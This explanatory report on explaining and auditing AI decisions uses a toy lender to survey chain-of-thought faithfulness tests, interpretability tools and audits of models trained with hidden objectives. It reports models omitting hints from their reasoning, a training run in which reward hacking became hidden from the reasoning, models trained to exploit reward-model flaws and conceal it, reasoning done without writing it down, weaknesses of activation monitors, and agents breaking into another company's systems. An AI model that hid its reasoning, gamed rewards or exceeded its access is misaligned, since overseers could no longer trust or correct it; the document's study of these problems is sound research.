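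| When the system gives an output | Users, people affected | Whether to accept or challenge it | Local; expert users may also want a global one |
| After an accident or complaint | Investigators, courts | What went wrong and how to prevent it | Both |

Their example for the first phase is a pair of neural networks that predict when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The two were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT, a fast method that usually gives results close to those of Integrated Gradients, showed that the second network gave more importance to age and gender, while the first relied more on measurements a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths.

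McDermid and colleagues warn that the first network is not necessarily less biased, since ignoring age and gender rarely removes bias. Scores near zero also don't prove that the network ignores age and gender. The comparison is still useful to a regulator, because the accuracy figures show almost no difference between the networks.

Safety engineers may accept a less readable model for phases when nobody has time to read an explanation. A driver could hardly use a continuous explanation of a self-driving car's decisions, but investigators would need one after a crash.

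Safety engineers normally justify releasing a system with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations from daily use could keep the case up to date. For example, the toy lender's case might assume that the income column contains each applicant's own income. The jump of 12 points would mean someone needs to recheck that assumption.

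## Whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its answer

Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with a language model rented from an AI company. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A loan officer pastes in an application, asks whether to approve it, and gets back "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. The lender has only black-box access, so it can't use gradients, but every decision comes with reasons that anyone can read.

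Unlike SHAP scores, a language model's explanation for refusing a loan is text that the model generates in the same way as any other. It might describe what led to the refusal, or only resemble the reasons people usually give for refusing loans.

### Reasoning, summaries and justifications

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Whatever the model has written becomes part of its input for the next word, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. A model that has already written "25 + 144 = 169" only has to take the square root of 169 to get the third side.

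Customers often don't see a model's stated reasoning. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, says that the service returns only the final output by default and adds summaries of the reasoning if the developer turns them on. A summary may leave out an important part of the reasoning.

If the officer asks the model "Why did you refuse?" after the decision, the reply is a justification that can't have affected the decision. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined ordinary calculation with stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

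### The hint test

Nobody has a full record of what influenced a language model's answer, so researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
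4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes the answers to 30 out of 100 questions and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, the score is 12 / 30, or 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which used six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

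Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, using 498 questions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The table gives the results for five of the six kinds of hint. (The sixth, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed few answers.)

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
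|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' stated reasoning mentioned hints most often when they involved breaking rules, and least often when they involved social pressure. This is a problem for the lender, because a loan officer who writes "I'm inclined to refuse this one, what do you think?" is applying social pressure.

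The models also differed widely, as the next table shows for seven of the 12. Its middle column uses a looser check. Any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor said", was counted, and only the unclear cases went to a panel of three language models. The last column gives a rough keyword count for the final answer alone.

| Model | Reasoning, stricter judge | Reasoning, looser check | Final answer |
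|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under the stricter judge and first under the looser check. For hints about the professor, the looser check found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. Reasoning can mention the professor and then present the answer as if it came from elsewhere. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs to know.

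DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's hint test and 39% on Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer score was higher because the hints were more explicit and the judge was more generous, and that the model itself may have changed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a hint-test score unless they know which hints and judge were used. Larger models were not clearly more open about using the hints than smaller ones.

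The last column matters most to a customer who sees only the final answer. Across all 12 models, keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Some of this gap may be harmless, because the prompt asked the model to select one answer and a short reply has little room for reasons. But a lender that reads only such replies would miss most of the influences mentioned in the reasoning.

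### A training run that hid the shortcuts

A developer can make a model's reasoning less informative without meaning to. During training, a program scores the model's work and adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. Sometimes the model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention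 rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

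This was one small run, and no Google product came out of it. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A customer can't tell from a model's reasoning whether its provider follows such a policy, because reasoning that never mentions a shortcut looks the same whether the model took no shortcuts or has learned not to mention them.

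### What a missing hint proves

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is not by itself an explanation of its answer. They would count it as one only if it were sound, included the reasons that mattered, and contained only reasons that the answer depended on. Many researchers ask for less, and 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of understanding the model.

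They also cite evidence that doesn't involve planted hints. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice options so that the right one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another case, a model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value, 13. It didn't note the mistake, so following its written steps would have led to a different answer.

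*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems in ordinary questions with no hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and argues for it differently each time. Something other than the sizes may then have decided the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

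Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be incomplete without being false. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, and it may leave out the hint. They tried three kinds of hint on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, so the model had been using its reasoning in those cases.

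In another experiment, they gave the model the original question without the hint, together with reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. The hinted answer became more likely even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. If c is the reasoning written without the hint, c′ the reasoning written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer, they measured the average of:

p(question without hint, c′) − p(question without hint, c)

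The positive result shows that the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence, so it was not just made up to fit the answer. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning affects the answer, but it would not help a loan applicant, because the reasoning could carry the influence of a postcode without mentioning it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For the professor hint, one model had a nearly 0.9 probability of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For the less obvious hints, extra attempts made little difference.

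The 0.9 is weak reassurance, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would have a 0.89 chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An applicant normally gets one explanation, which would have an 87% chance of omitting the hint. The study's automatic judge was also poor at recognising real mentions, although the results of the other tests held up when the team kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

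### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defends stated reasoning on different grounds. It argues that a model can use a simple hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C", without writing anything about it. But if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in that reasoning in some form.

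METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this by giving models clues to the answers to mathematics questions they had failed on all ten attempts. Some clues were plain, while others took work to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

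METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could decode only by writing out the steps. It found three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough to pass, which is a looser standard than the one in the hint test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR accepts this reasoning because it shows the calculation. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues.

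The standard suits METR's purpose of catching a model doing something it shouldn't. In a further test, another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It was right for 99.3% of the answers that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. This detector works well if clue use is common. If only 100 answers in 10,000 rely on a clue, it catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags about 376 others, so only about one in five flagged answers relies on a clue.

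The models in METR's tests often ignored the clues, so the team had to write an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. That prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often than usual, although the results held when the team made modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning.

METR's argument depends on which tasks a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, and newer models can solve more tasks without doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how difficult a mathematics problem could be before a model needed to write out its working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content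 out of their reasoning when told to, but could not easily keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

In a description of Astra quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintentional. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the decrease, because Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths.

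*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of models that preceded Astra, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power. A customer who can choose between models could accept the extra computing to get reasoning that is easier to monitor.

Deciding on a short loan application is probably an easy task in METR's sense, because a model could do it without writing out its reasoning. The lender can check by turning the reasoning off and asking for one-word decisions. If the decisions stay the same, the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, and METR's result gives the lender little basis for relying on what the model wrote.

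### Editing the application and asking again

Barez and colleagues count a stated reason as irrelevant if someone can replace it with its opposite and get the same answer. A customer with only black-box access usually can't edit the model's reasoning, but can edit the application. Zaman and Srivastava mention a family of tests that change a few words of the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. As with the tests of income in the toy score, the customer queries the model directly.

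Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions. The lender therefore has to send each version many times and compare the counts of each decision. It should replace facts rather than delete them, so that every version is still an ordinary application. It should also send a version with the same facts in a different order, to see how much the counts change when the facts stay the same.

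In this invented example, the lender sends each version of an application to the model 100 times. The original has one missed payment, two years at the address and a postcode in a poor district. The model refuses it 82 times. The stated reasons include the missed payment in 78 of those refusals, the short time at the address in 61, and the postcode in none.

| Version of the application | Refusals out of 100 |
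|---|---|
| Original | 82 |
| Same facts, different order | 80 |
| No missed payment | 74 |
| Twelve years at the address | 79 |
| No missed payment and twelve years at the address | 38 |
| Postcode in a wealthy district | 41 |

To tell a real difference from chance, the lender can compare it with its standard error. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of refusals for two versions and n is the number of runs for each, the standard error is:

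√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The original and the version with no missed payment differ by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the difference could easily be chance. With 400 runs of each, the standard error would be about 3 points, and a difference of 8 would be fairly convincing. For the new postcode, the difference is 41 points with a standard error of about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

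Changing both the missed payment and the address cut the refusals by more than half, while changing either one alone made little difference. Either fact seems to be enough for the model to refuse, so changing one still leaves the other as a reason to refuse. If the lender had changed only one fact at a time, it might have wrongly concluded that the model's stated reasons were false.

The explanations were also incomplete. The postcode had about as much effect as the two stated reasons together, but the model didn't mention it in any of 82 refusals. If the model mentioned it in even 4% of refusals, the chance of seeing no mention in 82 would be less than 4%. Asking for more explanations would therefore be a slow way to discover the postcode's role, while editing the postcode revealed it in 100 runs.

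The lender could first test the facts the law forbids it to use and those that may stand in for them, then replace the remaining facts one by one. The counts apply only to this application and this version of the model, so the lender would have to repeat the test on other applications and whenever the provider updates the model. The counts also don't show why the postcode affects the model's answer.

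Running six versions 100 times each takes 600 queries, which is too many for every refusal but manageable for a sample. If the lender copied the model's paragraph into a US refusal notice, the applicant would read about the missed payment and the address but not the postcode.

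## Auditing a language model with and without access to its internals

The lender found the postcode's effect because it had thought to change the postcode. Auditors often don't know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up this harder case by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

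### A model trained to exploit its grader

A second model, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and the hidden objective was to exploit them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired this objective. The model first trained on texts that included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford research paper, which supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

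If an auditor asks a model for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate, that one odd answer can't show that the model has learned what reward models favour. The auditor might discover this by reading the training documents, examining the model's internal activity, or collecting enough odd answers to guess what connects them.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column shows how each applies to the lender's language model.

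| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do about the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Change the postcode and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | A limited view inside, such as the probability of each possible next word | Read off the probability of "refuse" instead of running the model 100 times |
| White-box | Weights, gradients, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Look for the postcode in the model's internal activity |
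| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Search the training data for texts that link poor districts with unpaid loans |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they can find faults but can't prove there are none. They also can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter the company applied to its output. White-box access lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability returns.

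Much of this argument is about finding failures, which is a different task from explaining them. The paper also correctly points out that black-box explanation methods often mislead, but the gradient heatmaps that white-box access makes possible did poorly too, on X-rays and on models with planted faults.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that some audits may need more access, but treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It stresses that the same black-box test works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaking company secrets, and shows how the system really behaves. A result such as 82 refusals out of 100 is a fact about the model even if an explanation of its internals turns out to be wrong.

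Companies worry that auditors with white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests on a company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants.

Investigators sometimes have less than black-box access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. They therefore couldn't change one detail of a transcript and run the model again.

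### Probes

Like the concept-based method TCAV, a probe uses a small classifier to look for one property in a model's internal activity. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the lender's model distinguishes poor districts from wealthy ones. The auditor runs it on 2,000 labelled applications and records its activity at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers, h. The auditor then fits a list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

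probability of a poor district = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If the probe is right about 95% of new applications, the model's activity contains the information. Casper and colleagues are more interested in cases where the probe fails. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample answers.

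But a probe can fail because it is too simple or examines the wrong layer. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The postcode is part of the application, so we should expect the model's activity to reflect it somewhere, even if the model doesn't use it.

To test whether the model uses it, the auditor can remove it from the activity and let the model continue. If v is the list w scaled to length 1, the new activity is:

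h′ = h − (h · v) v

In the lender's test, a wealthy postcode cut refusals from 82 to 41 out of 100. If removing v had about the same effect, the auditor would have good evidence that the postcode affects the decision through this part of the activity.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. If dᵢ is the pattern for feature i and fᵢ, which is never negative, is its strength, a common version minimises:

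‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second part adds a penalty for every feature in use, which pushes the network toward short descriptions.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three patterns: (1, 0) for a missed payment, (0, 1) for a poor district, and (0.6, 0.8) for a risky applicant. It could rebuild the activity exactly either from the first two, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. The autoencoder uses the third because it has a lower sparsity penalty, so the auditor reads "risky applicant" and never sees the poor district.

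The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and guesses what it stands for. Researchers can check the guess by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. In an earlier audit of the model with the hidden objective, AI agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one whose training texts left out the fictional Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents.

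Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that after ordinary improvements to that network's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that neurons with unrelated jobs are not a general problem. If that is right, auditors could study neurons directly.

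### Tracing influence between features

A list of active features doesn't show which ones produced the answer. Attribution graphs estimate this with gradients. If y is the model's score for one answer minus its score for another, the influence of feature i is roughly:

fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

The same calculation between features at different layers gives the graph's links, which an auditor can follow from the input to the answer.

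Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, so it had worked out the sum before it used the calculator. Those features outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the calculator's result.

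In an invented example, a "91" feature of strength 4 and gradient 0.5 contributes +2 towards 491, and a "92" feature of strength 3 and gradient −0.4 contributes −1.2. The total is +0.8, which favours 491. These are estimates, and a gradient can be near zero where an effect has levelled off, as it was for the dense shadow on the X-ray. Suppressing the "91" features and running the model again would be a more direct test.

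### Translating activity into text

All these methods give the auditor numbers or short labels to interpret. The simplest way to get words is to use a lens, which converts the activity at one layer into a list of likely words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses.

*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open questions about another model's internal activity. An auditor could ask, "Does the model think this applicant is poor?" But the language model may guess a plausible answer from the question's wording alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such tools, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%.

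Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids asking a question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the activity, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activity as ĥ.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make ĥ close to h, and improves the second copy's rebuilding.

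The measure of success is:

1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activity. A score of 0 means the translator does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score could mean that the two copies had developed a private code. The team therefore paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The team replaced the rabbits with mice in the description, rebuilt the activity from the edited text, and pushed the model's real activity in that direction. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse"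 and "house" about half the time.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilding improved. This makes sense, because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activity, and a false detail on the right subject can help. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But the team could check only statements about the input text. Statements about what the model was planning might be more or less reliable.

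### A second audit of the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the model with the hidden objective to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents could talk to the model, and some could also use a translator, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, an agent had to show that the model had learned about the flaws of reward models as a known phenomenon.

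Agents with a translator could do this without any training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, applied the translator to the answer and read a phrase like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the flaws of reward models.

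Giving agents more training data to search did not always help either. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse, because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. The translator helped those agents, but it was almost a distraction for agents with only the first-stage data.

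The test favoured the translator in two ways. The team applied it to a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. A translator for a later layer described individual biases but not the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two team members had graded by hand.

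### White-box tools against plain questioning

Tests on one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The milder training used only examples of answers that didn't reveal it, while the stricter training also penalised admissions.

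An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. It always had ordinary chat access. At the end of each run it could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

The three most useful tools were all black-box. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the auditor chose. In some versions, a second language model helped by writing many varied prompts for the agent.

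| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was the worst of the five white-box tools. It often made models claim faults they didn't have, so the agents wasted time on them. The other four were sparse autoencoders, a lens, a tool that describes activity in words, and another kind of steering. The next table compares the average for all five with chat alone.

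| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admissions | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, these differences nearly cancel out. The four white-box tools other than honesty steering averaged about three points above chat alone.

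The white-box tools did not beat plain questioning by much, and they clearly lost to questioning with a helper. That advantage came entirely from the helper, since the same black-box tools gave no advantage without it. The agents often left tools unused, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. A more capable agent, or a helper that chose where to look inside the model, might get more from white-box access too. The autoencoder, the lens and the description tool also examined activity from only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

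The results varied by behaviour. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with the description tool, and 15 with text completion and a helper. Another model praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested to the agent what to test.

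### Finding a behaviour and finding its cause

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know what each model did, and asking a model many varied questions is a good way to find out. The goal of the second audit of the hidden objective was to explain why the model behaved as it did. In that audit, the translator helped agents find the cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

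A case from Anthropic shows how the kinds of access can complement each other. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The behaviour was obvious from the outputs. Translations of the model's internal activity showed references to the other language long before the answer began, as if the user were a native speaker of that language writing in English. This led the team to suspect a particular kind of faulty training data. They used outside-the-box access to confirm it, finding data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

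Auditors who want to know whether a postcode affects a model's loan decisions should probably start by querying the model, even if they have its weights. They would need its internals or training data to find out why the postcode affects the decisions.

### Monitoring internal activity in use

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more problems, so Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve,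 test and deploy monitors that inspect the model's internal activity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to detect when Opus 4.6's activity indicated that it was in a test. For each conversation, they translated the model's activity at 50 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) into descriptions, and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned a test. In seven of 16 sets of test conversations, this method flagged more than 5% of the conversations, although the model had never written that it suspected a test. It also wrongly flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests.

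Small error rates add up, as they do in daily drift tests on many features. With 50 descriptions per conversation, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per description becomes about 4.9% per harmless conversation. The monitor can also miss short passages. If the relevant passage takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token answer, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 22% chance of including any of it. In one of the tests, the translations flagged fewer conversations than a plain reading of the model's text did, apparently for this reason. Even the tokens right next to the relevant passage showed no sign of it.

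Checking every token this way would take a lot of compute, because each description can run to several hundred tokens. A probe needs only one weighted sum per token, so it can check every token, but it returns a number without an explanation. An operator could run probes on all conversations and generate descriptions of the model's activity only where a probe raises an alert. The engineer investigating the alert could then compare the description with the conversation.

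*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a paper from Barclays, points out that banks work under strict rules on fairness and accountability. This gives them a particular interest in such tools. The toy lender can't use them while it rents its model, but it could still track attribution drift with queries. If it switched to a model with published weights, it could train the postcode probe on its own applications and test, after each update, whether removing the postcode from the model's activity still changed its decisions.

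## Whether poor explanations lower trust

A poor explanation can lower trust directly only if something about it looks wrong to the reader. Auditors can test whether an explanation matches the model, but most users can't. A loan officer who reads that the model refused someone over a missed payment can't see that the postcode mattered too, so the omission gives the officer no reason to trust the model less.

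Researchers also mean different things by "poor". An explanation may misdescribe the model, contain false statements about the world, or just be unconvincing.

### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied faithfulness itself. They asked people online to play a social media manager looking for offensive tweets, and got 286 usable responses. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again with a model's labels on the screen. The model was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. (The worst one had learned from reversed labels.)

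Some participants saw only the model's label. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that most influenced the model or words picked at random. To check the highlights, the team cut each tweet down to those four words and ran the model again. It gave the same label at least 97% of the time with the influential words, and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

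The table gives stated trust, averaged over 19 questionnaire items.

| Model's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The middle row supports the claim that poor explanations lower trust. Random highlights significantly reduced trust, while faithful ones left it unchanged. But faithful highlights never raised trust above its level without highlights, and the model's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did.

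People's behaviour didn't always match the trust they reported. The team counted how often someone gave up a correct label for the model's wrong one. With the 97% model, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none, even though the people without highlights had reported the most trust. These figures are rough because the model was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to follow a mistake. With the 76% model, the figure was between 11% and 13% in all three groups. People with random highlights did depart from the model more often when they had first made the same mistake as it, correcting the mistake in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for people with faithful highlights.

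Random highlights often fall on words like "the", so they are easy to recognise as nonsense, whereas faithful highlights in an offensive tweet probably fall on the insult. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being faithful from that of looking sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept sensible-looking highlights that had nothing to do with the model.

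### Explanations that are wrong but plausible

According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some studies found that even incorrect explanations raised trust, while others found that nonsensical ones could harm it. Both findings could be true if people react only to errors they notice.

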